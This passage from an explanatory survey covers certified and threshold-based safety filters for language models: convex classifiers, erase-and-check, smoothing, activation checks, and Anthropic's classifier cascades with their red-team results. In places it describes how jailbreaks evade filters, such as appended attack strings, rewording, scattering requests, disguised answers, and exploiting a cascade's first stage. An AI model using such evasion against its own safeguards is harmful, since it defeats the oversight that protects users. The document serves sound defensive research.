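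Reversing the design would certify harmless inputs but not harmful ones. Because attackers only try to make harmful inputs look harmless, the defender can give up certificates for harmless inputs in return for a quick way to compute them for harmful ones.

The same calculation works at any threshold. If the filter flags scores above $t$, the defender subtracts $t$ from the score in the formula for the radius. Calculating the certified detection rate at every threshold and attack budget therefore takes little compute.

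Calibrating with a margin requires a proof, which the lower limit also provides if the attack budget covers what attackers actually do. For example, with a budget of 1, the malicious file at $(3, 4)$ cannot score below $21 - 10 = 11$.

### How well the convex design works

Pfrommer and colleagues compared feature-convex networks with other certification methods. Randomized smoothing classifies thousands of noisy copies of an input and certifies the majority answer with high probability. Splitting noise is a related deterministic method. α,β-CROWN calculates limits on the output of an ordinary network, and Cayley layers limit how fast a network's score can change.

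The tests included telling handwritten threes from eights in the MNIST collection, sorting malware in the Malimg collection, and telling cats from dogs in the CIFAR-10 image collection. Each classifier used the threshold at which it was equally accurate on both classes.

| Method | Malimg accuracy | Time per file | Cats and dogs accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-convex | 97.9% | 0.003 s | 68.0% | 0.002 s |
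| Randomized smoothing, Gaussian noise | 98.0% | 112 s | 65.0% | 5.8 s |
| Splitting noise | 98.6% | 995 s | 73.0% | 0.8 s |
| α,β-CROWN | 97.7% | 6.1 s | 61.6% | 9.1 s |
| Cayley layers | Not tested | Not tested | 76.1% | 0.04 s |

On MNIST, the feature-convex network was 99 per cent accurate and took less than 0.002 seconds per image, compared with about 2 seconds for randomized smoothing. When the attack budget limited the sum of the changes, its certified radii were similar to or larger than those of every other method on all the datasets. On Malimg, they were about 100 times as large as those from randomized smoothing.

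The advantage disappeared under other measures of the change. For straight-line distance, the radii were generally slightly smaller than those from smoothing with Gaussian noise. For the largest change to any one pixel, a specialized network had much larger radii on MNIST. Pfrommer and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the gradient. In a large image, the score depends only a little on any one pixel, so the gradient's largest entry is small. The sum of its entries grows with the number of pixels, which shrinks the radius.

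On cats and dogs, the classifier is 68 per cent accurate for both classes, so it gets 32 per cent of each wrong before anyone attacks. Certificates on the remaining images do not make up for that. Cayley layers were more accurate and took only a few hundredths of a second, so the convex design's speed would seldom be the deciding factor here.

#### What the malware test leaves out

The Malimg results look more useful for a safety filter, but the test contained no harmless files. Licences generally prevent researchers from sharing ordinary commercial programs, so Pfrommer and colleagues used one malware family, Allaple.A, to stand in for them. The classifier had to separate Allaple.A from 24 other families. Its accuracy and certificates could be quite different on real harmless software.

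Each pixel in a Malimg image represents one byte of a file, so a certified radius of 100 for the sum of changes means that an attacker could rewrite any 100 bytes and still not get the file through. But inserting a single byte near the beginning shifts all the later ones, which can change more than 200,000 pixels. Pfrommer and colleagues also note that reordering unrelated instructions can produce a large change, and they do not expect the method to have an immediate practical effect on malware detection. A monotone classifier with suitable features could ignore the inserted byte, but it would have no guarantee if the attacker rewrote a malicious byte.

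#### What convex classifiers can fit

Without a feature map, the inputs that a convex classifier passes form a convex region. If it passes two inputs, it also passes every input on the straight line between them. The classifier can therefore fit a set of training examples perfectly only if no harmful example is a weighted average of harmless ones.

Requiring the harmless region to be convex can fail in simple cases. If harmless examples form a ring around a cluster of harmful ones, any convex region that contains the ring also contains the cluster. A feature map can fix this by adding the absolute value of each measurement as a feature, so that the classifier can flag inputs whose absolute values are all small. When the attacker is limited by the total size of the changes, adding these features can double the map's Lipschitz constant, which would halve the certified radius if the score and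 gradient stayed the same. In the cats and dogs test, the feature map improved accuracy but generally reduced the certified radii.

The restriction is weaker when there are many features. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that a convex classifier can almost surely fit random points perfectly if there are at least as many features as points. Such points have no pattern to learn, so a classifier that fits them perfectly has only memorized them.

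The theorem does not settle the case of cats and dogs, which has 10,000 training images but only 3,072 features per image. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore tried to rebuild each cat image as a weighted average of all the dog images, and each dog image as a weighted average of all the cat images. This failed for every image, so a convex classifier with perfect training accuracy must exist. The best convex classifier they trained without a feature map reached 73.4 per cent on the training images, and 57.3 per cent on new images when cats were the protected class. They pose finding a classifier with perfect training accuracy as an open problem, but even that classifier might do poorly on new images.

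## What can be guaranteed for filters that read language?

The guarantees for monotone and feature-convex classifiers apply to inputs that are lists of features or numbers. A filter for a language model reads text, which an attacker can pad with nonsense, alter word by word or rephrase completely. Researchers can prove that a filter withstands a limited amount of added text. They can also prove that it withstands a few replaced words, but this is more demanding. They have no comparable proof for free rephrasing, which takes no technical skill.

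### Erase-and-check

Some automated attacks search for a short string that gets a harmful request past a filter when the attacker adds it to the end. Erase-and-check, the method of Kumar and colleagues, counters such strings by deleting them. The defender needs an ordinary filter and a number $d$, the length in tokens of the longest string to guard against. The method then works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
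2. Delete the last token and run the filter on the rest.
3. Repeat until $d$ tokens are gone.
4. Flag the prompt if the filter flagged any of these versions.

Suppose $d$ is 20 and an attacker adds six tokens to a harmful request. The sixth deletion leaves the original request, so if the filter flags the original, erase-and-check also flags the disguised version, whichever tokens the attacker chose.

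In general, let $P$ be a harmful prompt and $A$ any added string of at most $d$ tokens. One of the versions of $P + A$ is $P$ itself, so

$$\Pr(\text{erase-and-check flags } P + A) \;\ge\; \Pr(\text{the filter flags } P)$$

Averaging over harmful prompts shows that the detection rate under attack is at least as high as the filter's detection rate on undisguised prompts. The defender can therefore measure this guaranteed minimum without collecting any attacks.

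The same argument applies to scores. If $s$ is the filter's score, erase-and-check effectively uses the highest score among all versions of the prompt, which for $P + A$ is at least $s(P)$. A defender who caps the miss rate can therefore set the threshold using the filter's ordinary scores for undisguised harmful prompts, without the margin that other disguises require.

#### Why harmless prompts get no guarantee

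The filter blocks a prompt if it flags even one version of it, so an outsider can get a harmless prompt blocked by making just one version look harmful. Kumar and colleagues accept this because they assume nobody attacks harmless prompts.

Some false alarms are unavoidable even without an attacker. If the filter flags "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb", erase-and-check must also flag "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb shelter", because deleting the last word of the second prompt gives the first. The password manager in the monotone example had the same problem.

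Extra checks also give the filter more chances to flag a harmless prompt. If it wrongly flags each version of the prompt 0.1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, 21 checks give a false-alarm rate of $1 - 0.999^{21}$, or about 2.1 per cent. In practice the versions are nearly identical, so their errors tend to coincide and the overall rate should be lower.

The number of checks grows quickly if the attacker can add text elsewhere. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the method needs:

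| What the attacker may add | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 19,811 |
| Up to 3 separate tokens anywhere | About 167 million |

#### Measured results

Kumar and colleagues first used Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, as the filter. It flagged 92 per cent of 520 harmful prompts, so the guaranteed detection rate is 92 per cent. With $d$ set to 20 and deletions only from the end, erase-and-check passed 97 per cent of 520 harmless prompts. At that rate, a service that receives 10,000 harmless messages a day would have about 300 false alarms a day.

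DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, flagged all 120 harmful test prompts and wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of the harmless ones. With so few harmful prompts, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5 per cent. Checking for a block of up to 30 tokens anywhere in a prompt took 0.3 seconds, but checking for six separate tokens took 28 seconds.

The false-alarm figures are probably optimistic. ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts when asked for "safe and useful" ones, and a typical example asks about the life of Marie Curie. The prompts averaged only about 15 tokens, so deleting 20 would leave most of them empty. Longer prompts, or prompts with alarming words, would be a much harder test.

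Kumar and colleagues also built faster versions without a guarantee. One checks a random 30 per cent of the shortened prompts, and it caught more than 90 per cent of prompts with added strings of up to 20 tokens. But the attack that produced those strings targeted the filter alone, and an attack designed against the random version might succeed more often.

#### Taking a majority vote instead

Kumar and colleagues compared erase-and-check with a version of randomized smoothing that checks the same shortened prompts but flags the original only if the filter flags more than half of them. If the filter flags $s$ versions of an undisguised harmful prompt, the longest added string that this vote could possibly withstand is

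$$\min\left(s-1,\; \lfloor d/2 \rfloor\right)$$

When $d$ is 20, the vote can withstand at most 10 added tokens. The limit is often lower, because a harmful request soon becomes a harmless fragment as tokens are removed from its end. If the filter flags the full request and five shortened versions, $s$ is 6 and the vote can withstand at most five added tokens, while erase-and-check can withstand 20. On 50 harmful prompts, erase-and-check had a much better guarantee.

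Majority voting and erase-and-check differ only in how many versions of a prompt must be flagged before the prompt itself is flagged. Majority voting treats missing a harmful prompt and flagging a harmless one as equally bad. Erase-and-check is better at catching harmful prompts because it gives up all protection against wrongly flagging altered harmless ones.

### Randomized smoothing for one class

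Smoothing can also give one-sided guarantees, and the underlying mathematics is simplest for inputs made of numbers, such as images. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an input $x$, following a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. Let $p$ be the probability that the filter flags a noisy copy. If an attacker then shifts the input by a straight-line distance $r$, the new probability is at least

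$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

The proof constructs the worst filter that flags a share $p$ of the noisy copies of $x$. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, this filter flags the copies that the shift makes relatively rarest, which are those farthest in the opposite direction to the shift. Along the shift's direction, the copies of $x$ follow a bell curve centred on 0, and the worst filter flags everything below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The shift moves the centre to $r$, so the share below that point becomes the expression above.

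Suppose the filter flags 99 per cent of the noisy copies and the attacker moves the input by $\sigma$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33, the filter still flags at least $\Phi(1.33)$, or about 91 per cent, of the new copies. This bound holds however complicated the filter is.

#### Moving the threshold

The defender can flag an input whenever its flag probability $p$ exceeds a chosen threshold $t$, rather than following the majority. A harmful input then stays flagged under shifts of up to $\sigma\,(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(t))$. Lowering $t$ strengthens the guarantee for harmful inputs and weakens it for harmless ones. The table assumes flag probabilities of 99 per cent for a harmful input and 1 per cent for a harmless one.

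| Threshold $t$ | Largest shift withstood, harmful input | Largest shift withstood, harmless input |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.33\sigma$ | $2.33\sigma$ |
| 10% | $3.61\sigma$ | $1.04\sigma$ |
| 2% | $4.38\sigma$ | $0.27\sigma$ |

The two shifts always add up to $4.65\sigma$, much as the two attack budgets added up in the detection game. A defender facing a one-sided attacker can use nearly all of this total for harmful inputs, as long as noise does not raise the probability of flagging ordinary harmless inputs above $t$.

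The defender can only estimate $p$, and a good estimate takes many runs of the model. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) gives the usual number as about 2,000 runs per input. Even if all 2,000 runs produce a flag, the defender can conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence only that $p$ is above 99.65 per cent. With a majority vote, that limits the guarantee to about $2.7\sigma$.

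#### Hiding words instead of adding noise

Nobody can add a small random number to a word. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, instead hide most of the tokens at random and ask the filter to judge the prompt from the rest. If a prompt has $N$ tokens, the filter sees $k$ of them, and the attacker replaces $R$, then the chance that the filter sees none of the replacements is

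$$h = \binom{N-R}{k} \bigg/ \binom{N}{k}$$

In those cases the filter receives the same tokens as before and gives the same answer, so the flag probability falls by at most $1 - h$.

Suppose the filter is given 10 of a prompt's 100 tokens and flags a harmful prompt 99 per cent of the time. The guarantee then covers six replaced tokens with a majority vote and 18 with a threshold of 10 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent is the difficult part, because nine tenths of the prompt is hidden, so Cheng and colleagues train their model on partly hidden prompts.

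Their published rule overstates the guarantee. It certifies $R$ replacements whenever $p$ exceeds $1-h$, which only ensures that the flag probability stays above zero. Their filter decides by majority vote, so the probability must stay above one half. In the example, the rule would certify 35 replacements instead of six. Their measured results do not depend on the rule. On Llama 3, the defence reduced the success rate of automated attacks from 84.2 per cent to 1.2 per cent.

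Zargarbashi and colleagues show how quickly such guarantees weaken with each added token. They used a model that sorts news articles into four topics, and calculated the share of articles for which a certificate rules out any change in the assigned topic. They also tested a method that uses less computation, needing only one model run to decide whether to approve an input as robust.

| Inserted tokens | Certified by standard smoothing | Approved by the cheaper method |
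|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% |

The method that needs less computation gives only an average guarantee. It approves a decision that an attack has changed for at most 5 per cent of all inputs. Like CORA's limit on harmful actions, this limit can hold even if an attacker gets every harmful input through, because harmful inputs are rare. To limit the error rate on harmful inputs, the defender would need to calibrate on those inputs alone.

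### What cost-sensitive smoothing adds

Ordinary smoothing protects against every change of label, including harmless mix-ups between two kinds of harm. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, count only the changes that matter to the defender. If $p_{\text{top}}$ is the probability of the most common label among the noisy copies and $p_{\text{costly}}$ that of the most common label that would be a costly mistake, the guarantee covers shifts of up to

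$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{top}}) - \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{costly}})\right]$$

Suppose a filter labels the noisy copies of an input as malware 60 per cent of the time, as fraud 35 per cent and as harmless 5 per cent. The ordinary guarantee compares malware with fraud and covers a shift of $0.32\sigma$. If only the harmless label is a serious mistake, the guarantee covers $0.95\sigma$. Merging malware and fraud into one class raises the guarantee to $1.64\sigma$, because the filter then flags 95 per cent of the copies.

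Xin and colleagues prove that with only two labels, the cost-sensitive formula gives the same result as the ordinary one. Any gain for a filter that only flags or passes therefore has to come from training. Their training method rewards larger guarantees on examples where a mistake is serious.

They tested it on photographs of skin lesions, treating a missed cancer as ten times as bad as a false alarm. The guarantee had to cover a shift of 0.5, with $\sigma$ also set to 0.5.

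| Training | Cancers detected and certified | Cancers detected without attack | Share of cancer diagnoses that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best symmetric method | 21.1% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Best method that only reweights the examples | 21.7% | 23.5% | 39.6% |
| Xin and colleagues | 34.4% | 41.3% | 52.0% |

The method found more cancers without making its diagnoses less reliable, so it did more than move the threshold. But even with no attacker present, it still missed 59 per cent of cancers. The classifiers chose the most common label among the noisy copies, which favours the majority class when cancers are rare, so a lower threshold might also have helped.

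On everyday images, simple reweighting produced most of the gain. When the defender protected one of ten classes, the certified share rose from 27.3 per cent with the best symmetric method to 53.5 per cent with reweighting and 54.8 per cent with the new method. A team that already uses smoothing should therefore try reweighting first, though the lesion results show that it does not always work.

### Checking a filter's internal activity

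*Beyond Red-Teaming* studies what happens inside the filter, which avoids the problem of measuring changes to text. A filter built on a language model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, called activations. A final layer multiplies these by fixed weights, adds them up and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The study draws a region around the activations of known harmful texts, then checks whether the final layer would flag every point in it.

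In the simplest version, the region is a box. If activation $i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$ and has weight $w_i$, the lowest possible total in the box is

$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i)$$

where $b$ is a constant. The lowest total always occurs at a corner, with each activation at whichever end of its range lowers the sum most. If the score at this corner is above the threshold, the final layer flags the whole box. The check takes one pass through the weights.

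The study trained three filters for toxic language, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, and drew boxes around the activations of 10,000 toxic texts. Every configuration failed because it included at least one point that the final layer would pass as harmless. This was true with one large box or several smaller ones, and at both of the filter thresholds used.

#### What a counterexample means

A counterexample is a list of activations, and there may be no text that produces it. Suppose a final layer has weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −1, and harmful texts produce the activations $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 2)$. Their totals are 1 and 3, so a filter that flags totals above zero catches both. The smallest upright box around them includes the corner $(1, 2)$, whose total is −1. The check fails, although the filter may catch every real harmful text. The study rotates its boxes to fit the data more closely,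 but a rotated box can still have corners that contain no data.

These filters missed real harmful texts. The lowest scores among the 10,000 toxic texts were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all far below the thresholds. A box that contains a missed text must fail the check, so the defender learns nothing more from the results for the single large boxes than from running the filters on those 10,000 texts.

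A box that passed would not guarantee that the filter catches disguised texts either, because an attacker's rewording could move a harmful text's activations outside the box. Even undisguised harmful texts often fall outside it. The study's box for Llama, drawn around 9,900 toxic texts, contained only 23 of 100 new ones. The box for GPT-2 also contained many harmless texts, so a filter that flagged everything inside it would raise many false alarms.

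#### What the coverage figures mean

The study also replaced the boxes with overlapping bell curves and calculated how much of this modelled distribution of harmful texts scores above the threshold. At each filter's standard threshold, coverage was 90 per cent for GPT-2, 80 per cent for Llama and 55 per cent for BERT. It then tried a lower threshold, just low enough to catch all of 100 harmful test texts. For Llama the two thresholds were the same. The table compares coverage with the filters' results on those 100 harmful texts and 100 harmless ones:

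| Filter and threshold | Coverage of the modelled distribution | Harmful test texts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard | 55% | 86% | 6% |
| BERT, lower | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2, standard | 90% | 85% | 25% |
| GPT-2, lower | 98% | 100% | 83% |
| Llama, both | 80% | 100% | 3% |

Coverage is a poor guide to which filter works best. Llama has lower coverage than GPT-2 at the standard threshold but detects more harmful texts and raises far fewer false alarms. Part of the difference may come from Llama's fitted curves, which ignore relationships between activations. At the lower threshold, BERT has perfect coverage but raises false alarms on 59 of 100 harmless texts.

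The method may still help a team find where a filter is weak, because it is quick and requires no attacks. But it checks only the last layer, and a guarantee against disguised prompts would also need a bound on how far a change in the text can move the activations.

### Rewording and the gap between certificates and security

A request can be worded in thousands of ways, most of which share few tokens with the original. If an attacker has rewritten the whole request, erase-and-check cannot recover the original, because deleting tokens does not bring back the missing words. *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit by Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), makes this point about fluent attacks in general, where deleting a short passage does not undo the disguise.

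A larger attack budget would not solve the problem. A request can stay harmful after every token is replaced, and adding the single word "shelter" can make one harmless. A budget large enough to cover a complete rewording would also cover changing a harmful prompt into almost any harmless prompt of similar length, so a filter with a guarantee for that budget would have to flag nearly everything.

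#### The case against relying on certificates

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. Their examples concern small numerical changes to inputs, but several of their objections also apply to language filters.

A certificate proves only that a decision is stable, so an attacked input that has already fooled the classifier can receive a certificate for the wrong label. This is less of a problem for a one-sided filter, which never certifies a decision to pass. A defender can also measure the certified detection rate on prompts already known to be harmful, as Kumar and colleagues did. But a prompt that passes erase-and-check may still be harmful, either because the filter would have missed the original or because the attacker reworded it.

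The defender and the attacker may also measure changes differently. Suppose an input has 10,000 numerical features and a certificate covers changes up to a straight-line distance of 1. Changing every feature by slightly more than 0.01 exceeds that distance, even though each change is tiny. Rewording text is a more extreme case of this mismatch.

Certificates might help attackers. If a service reveals how large a change each decision withstands, attackers know which changes are not worth trying. A defender can prevent this by keeping the certificates private. Cullen and colleagues worry more that the word "guarantee" may lead an organization to neglect its other defences.

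#### The defenders' reply

Cullen and colleagues also consider the reply that a partial guarantee is better than none, which has some support from Kumar and colleagues' work. Kumar and colleagues report that a 20-token string can reduce GPT-3.5's accuracy on harmful prompts to 16 per cent, whereas erase-and-check with Llama 2 would still detect at least 92 per cent of harmful prompts with any such string added at the end. Defences without guarantees often fail when attacks change. For example, filters that flag improbable text catch nonsense strings but miss natural-looking ones. Erase-and-check withstands both if the added text is short enough.

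Blocking added strings barely hinders attackers who can reword a request just as easily, and language models can already do the rewording automatically. The guarantee is more valuable when an attacker has only a ready-made string, or when rewording would spoil the request, for instance because it contains exact computer code. In either case, the defender has to weigh the guarantee against the extra checks and false alarms.

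Another reply is to make the assumptions more realistic. SmoothLLM, a defence that makes random character changes to copies of a prompt and takes a vote on the model's answers, originally came with a guarantee that assumed an attack string always fails once at least $k$ of its characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two language models. Attacks became less successful as more characters changed, but their success rate did not drop to zero. For one attack on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

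$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

With six changed characters, this gives an attack success rate of about 4 per cent. The paper therefore assumes that an attack fails at least 95 per cent of the time after six changes, and uses this to calculate how many copies the vote needs.

This describes known attacks better, but it no longer guarantees protection against every string within the budget. Even for known attacks, an average success rate of 4 per cent could mean that each string works occasionally or that a few strings work nearly every time. Extra copies help only in the first case, and an attacker would choose the strings that keep working.

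#### Bringing some rewording inside the budget

Kumar and colleagues suggest extending certificates to attacks that alter the harmful request itself. *CluCERT* (2025) does this in part, by replacing random words with others of similar meaning and taking a vote across the results. Its certificate can cover a few changed words, but not a request that the attacker has turned into a story or spread over several messages.

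A defender can also list the rewordings that the system must withstand. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) does this for systems that compare the meanings of texts. The user supplies a finite list of edits that preserve the meaning, such as synonyms or a change from active to passive voice, and another of edits that change it, such as adding "not". The system should react little to the first list and strongly to the second. For a safety filter, the defender could run the filter on every rewording in the first list. The defender would then know the result for each of those rewordings, but an attacker can use an unlisted one.

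## How do deployed filters for language models trade missed harm against false alarms?

No certificate covers attackers who can reword text freely, so companies that run language models choose their filters' thresholds by testing. Anthropic and Google have published enough to show how they chose. Anthropic capped false alarms, while Google weighted each kind of error. In 2026, Anthropic accepted many more false alarms to release a more capable model.

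### Anthropic's first filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two filters that Anthropic placed around its Claude models. The developers first write a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for which topics the filters should block or allow. Language models then use these rules to write harmful and harmless examples, on which the filters are trained. One filter screens the user's input. The other scores the model's answer after every token and cuts it off once the score exceeds a threshold.

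Either filter can block an exchange, so the defender has two thresholds to choose. Sharma and colleagues searched through combinations of the two and kept the one that detected the most attempts in a collection of jailbreaks, subject to three limits:

| Harmless data | Limit on refusals |
|---|---|
| Conversations of several turns from WildChat, a collection of real chats | At most 0.5 percentage points more than without the filters |
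| Single questions from WildChat | At most 5% |
| OR-Bench, a set of prompts that sound more harmful than they are | At most 5 percentage points more than without the filters |

This is a Neyman-Pearson rule with three caps on false alarms. The OR-Bench cap protects people whose harmless prompts look like attacks. All three caps apply to the rates observed in the test data. They don't include the margin that the order-statistic algorithm would add, so the true rates could be higher.

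Sharma and colleagues applied the rule to two filters meant to block help with chemical weapons. On 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data, the model refused 95 per cent with the filters and 14 per cent without them. On 5,000 random conversations from Anthropic's chat service, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. With so few extra refusals, the true increase could be from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The filters also added 24 per cent to the cost of running the model.

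The same paper reports a large test by human attackers on a different system, an early prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and refused about 44 per cent of all traffic. About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. This shows what a very strict threshold can achieve, but no chat service could accept its false-alarm rate.

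When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the prototype's broader list of weapons, the false-alarm rate was about 1.74 per cent. That is more than four times the increase for chemical weapons alone, so the range of forbidden topics can matter as much as the threshold. The improved filters also stopped more of the attack prompts saved from the prototype's test, but nobody had designed those prompts to beat the improved filters.

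### Combining two filters

Letting either filter block an exchange reduces misses and adds false alarms. On a sample of the saved attack prompts, 14 per cent succeeded against the model alone, 2 per cent with the prototype's input filter and 0.5 per cent with both filters. Requiring both filters to agree has the opposite effect. If two filters each miss 10 per cent of harmful inputs and flag 1 per cent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, the results are:

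| Rule | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Block if either filter flags the input | 1% | 1.99% |
| Block only if both filters flag it | 19% | 0.01% |

A cascade saves computing by checking every input with a lightweight first stage and escalating only what it flags to a second stage that uses more computing and decides whether to refuse. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computing but does not by itself cause a refusal. A miss in the first stage is final, because the input never reaches the second stage. The first stage therefore needs a threshold low enough to escalate nearly everything harmful.

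Let $m_1$ and $a_1$ be the first stage's miss rate and false-alarm rate. Let $m_2$ and $a_2$ be the second stage's rates on the inputs that reach it. The cascade's rates are then

$$m = m_1 + (1-m_1)\,m_2, \qquad a = a_1\,a_2$$

Suppose the first stage escalates 5.5 per cent of harmless inputs and misses 2 per cent of harmful ones. The second stage flags 0.9 per cent of the harmless inputs it receives and misses 5 per cent of the harmful ones. Out of 10,000 harmless inputs, 550 go to the second stage and 5 end in a refusal, a false-alarm rate of 0.05 per cent. Together, the two stages miss 6.9 per cent of harmful inputs.

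Suppose an attacker finds a disguise that raises the first stage's miss rate to 40 per cent. The combined miss rate rises to 43 per cent, and even a perfect second stage could only lower it to 40 per cent.

### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic's testers later found two weaknesses in its first pair of filters. Attackers could scatter a request through a longer text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only when read with the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This classifier needed about 50 per cent more computing than the two filters it replaced.

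A cascade reduced the compute needed for filtering. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per input and the first stage uses $c_1$, harmless traffic uses an average of $c_1 + a_1$ units per input, where $a_1$ is the share that the first stage escalates. In the first version, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10 per cent of traffic, for an average of 0.43 units. The first stage accounted for 77 per cent of that, so a lighter second stage would have saved little. Cunningham and colleagues instead replaced the first stage with a probe, which reads activations that the guarded model has already computed. The probe adds almost no compute and escalates about 5.5 per cent of traffic, which cuts the average to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the earlier figure.

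The final system ran on real traffic throughout December 2025 and flagged 0.05 per cent of queries. That figure includes correct flags, so false alarms made up at most 0.05 per cent of traffic. The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative cost | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
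|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 28 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent that Sharma and colleagues reported. But the Cunningham group's own version of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic, so most of the drop came before the cascade was introduced. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it, and its clear advantage over them is that it uses less compute.

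The table also shows why a defender should not multiply error rates measured separately. The exchange classifier refused 0.038 per cent of traffic on its own. If a first stage escalated 10 per cent of traffic to a similar classifier, and the two stages made independent errors, the pair would refuse about 0.004 per cent. The actual cascade refused 0.036 per cent. Its second stage used a newer model, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that both stages flag many of the same harmless requests.

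#### How certain is the gain in security?

The exchange classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per query as the older filters, but this comparison is based on only 2 vulnerabilities against 13. If both systems were equally secure, we would expect the exchange classifier to have 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities, given its share of the queries, and it would have two or fewer by chance about one time in four. The counts are compatible with a true vulnerability rate anywhere from one-nineteenth to twice that of the older filters.

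The final system's single vulnerability doesn't prove that it is more secure either, since a result that good would occur about 15 per cent of the time if nothing had improved. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. A total that low would occur less than 5 per cent of the time if nothing had improved, so the newer designs are probably more secure as a group.

These calculations treat every query as an independent attempt, but one skilled person may send thousands of related queries, so the evidence looks stronger than it is. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between tests, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

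The attack times are similarly inconclusive. Four attacks on the older filters got all eight questions answered in at least half the detail, taking 27 hours on average. Only one attack did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. The one high-risk attack on the final system took 30 hours but did not get all eight questions answered.

Low rates of successful attacks among paid volunteers do not rule out stronger attacks. No participant found an attack on the cascade of two classifiers that worked on every question, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

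### Cheap monitors from the model's own activations

A probe uses activations that the language model already computes, so it only has to multiply them by learned weights and add the results. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

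Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested several such monitors on prompts about biological weapons. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did badly on long inputs, because a short dangerous passage hardly changed the average. A probe that took the highest value of a moving average did better, performing about as well as a separate classifier that used 2 per cent as much compute as the main model. Retraining a copy of the main model's last layer worked better still, slightly outperforming a classifier that used about 25 per cent as much compute as the main model.

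Either monitor, used as the first stage of a cascade, cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance. Some cascades did slightly better than their expensive second stage alone, because the first stage removed many more of the second stage's false alarms than of its correct detections. This advantage may disappear under attack if attackers can more easily find prompts that reliably get past the first stage. The study could not measure that risk because its test prompts came from attackers who were targeting other models and did not know about these monitors. The human attacks on the January 2026 system provide better evidence because its first stage was a probe.

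#### Training a probe for an asymmetric decision

A monitor that runs while the model writes an answer has to score each token, but the training data have only one label for the whole exchange. A harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. Ordinary training would increase the scores of those sentences too, causing false alarms on harmless answers that begin the same way.

Cunningham and colleagues first average the scores over 16 tokens to smooth out brief spikes. They then give the position $t$ with smoothed score $\bar z_t$ the weight

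$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

in the training loss, where $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. In a harmful exchange, the probe can score the opening low at almost no penalty as long as it scores the harmful part high. In a harmless exchange, any high score is expensive. With $\tau$ equal to 1, one position with a score of 3 among 99 with scores of −3 gets 80 per cent of the weight. This suits a filter that stops an answer at the first flag, because one bad moment is enough to cause a false alarm.

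For escalated exchanges, the final system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the second-stage classifier's. The probe and classifier make less similar errors than two separate classifiers do, so one often corrects the other. The combination let through fewer saved attacks than either did alone. But the probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, so a poorly chosen setting could make more of the false alarms fall on scientists.

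### Google's weighted errors

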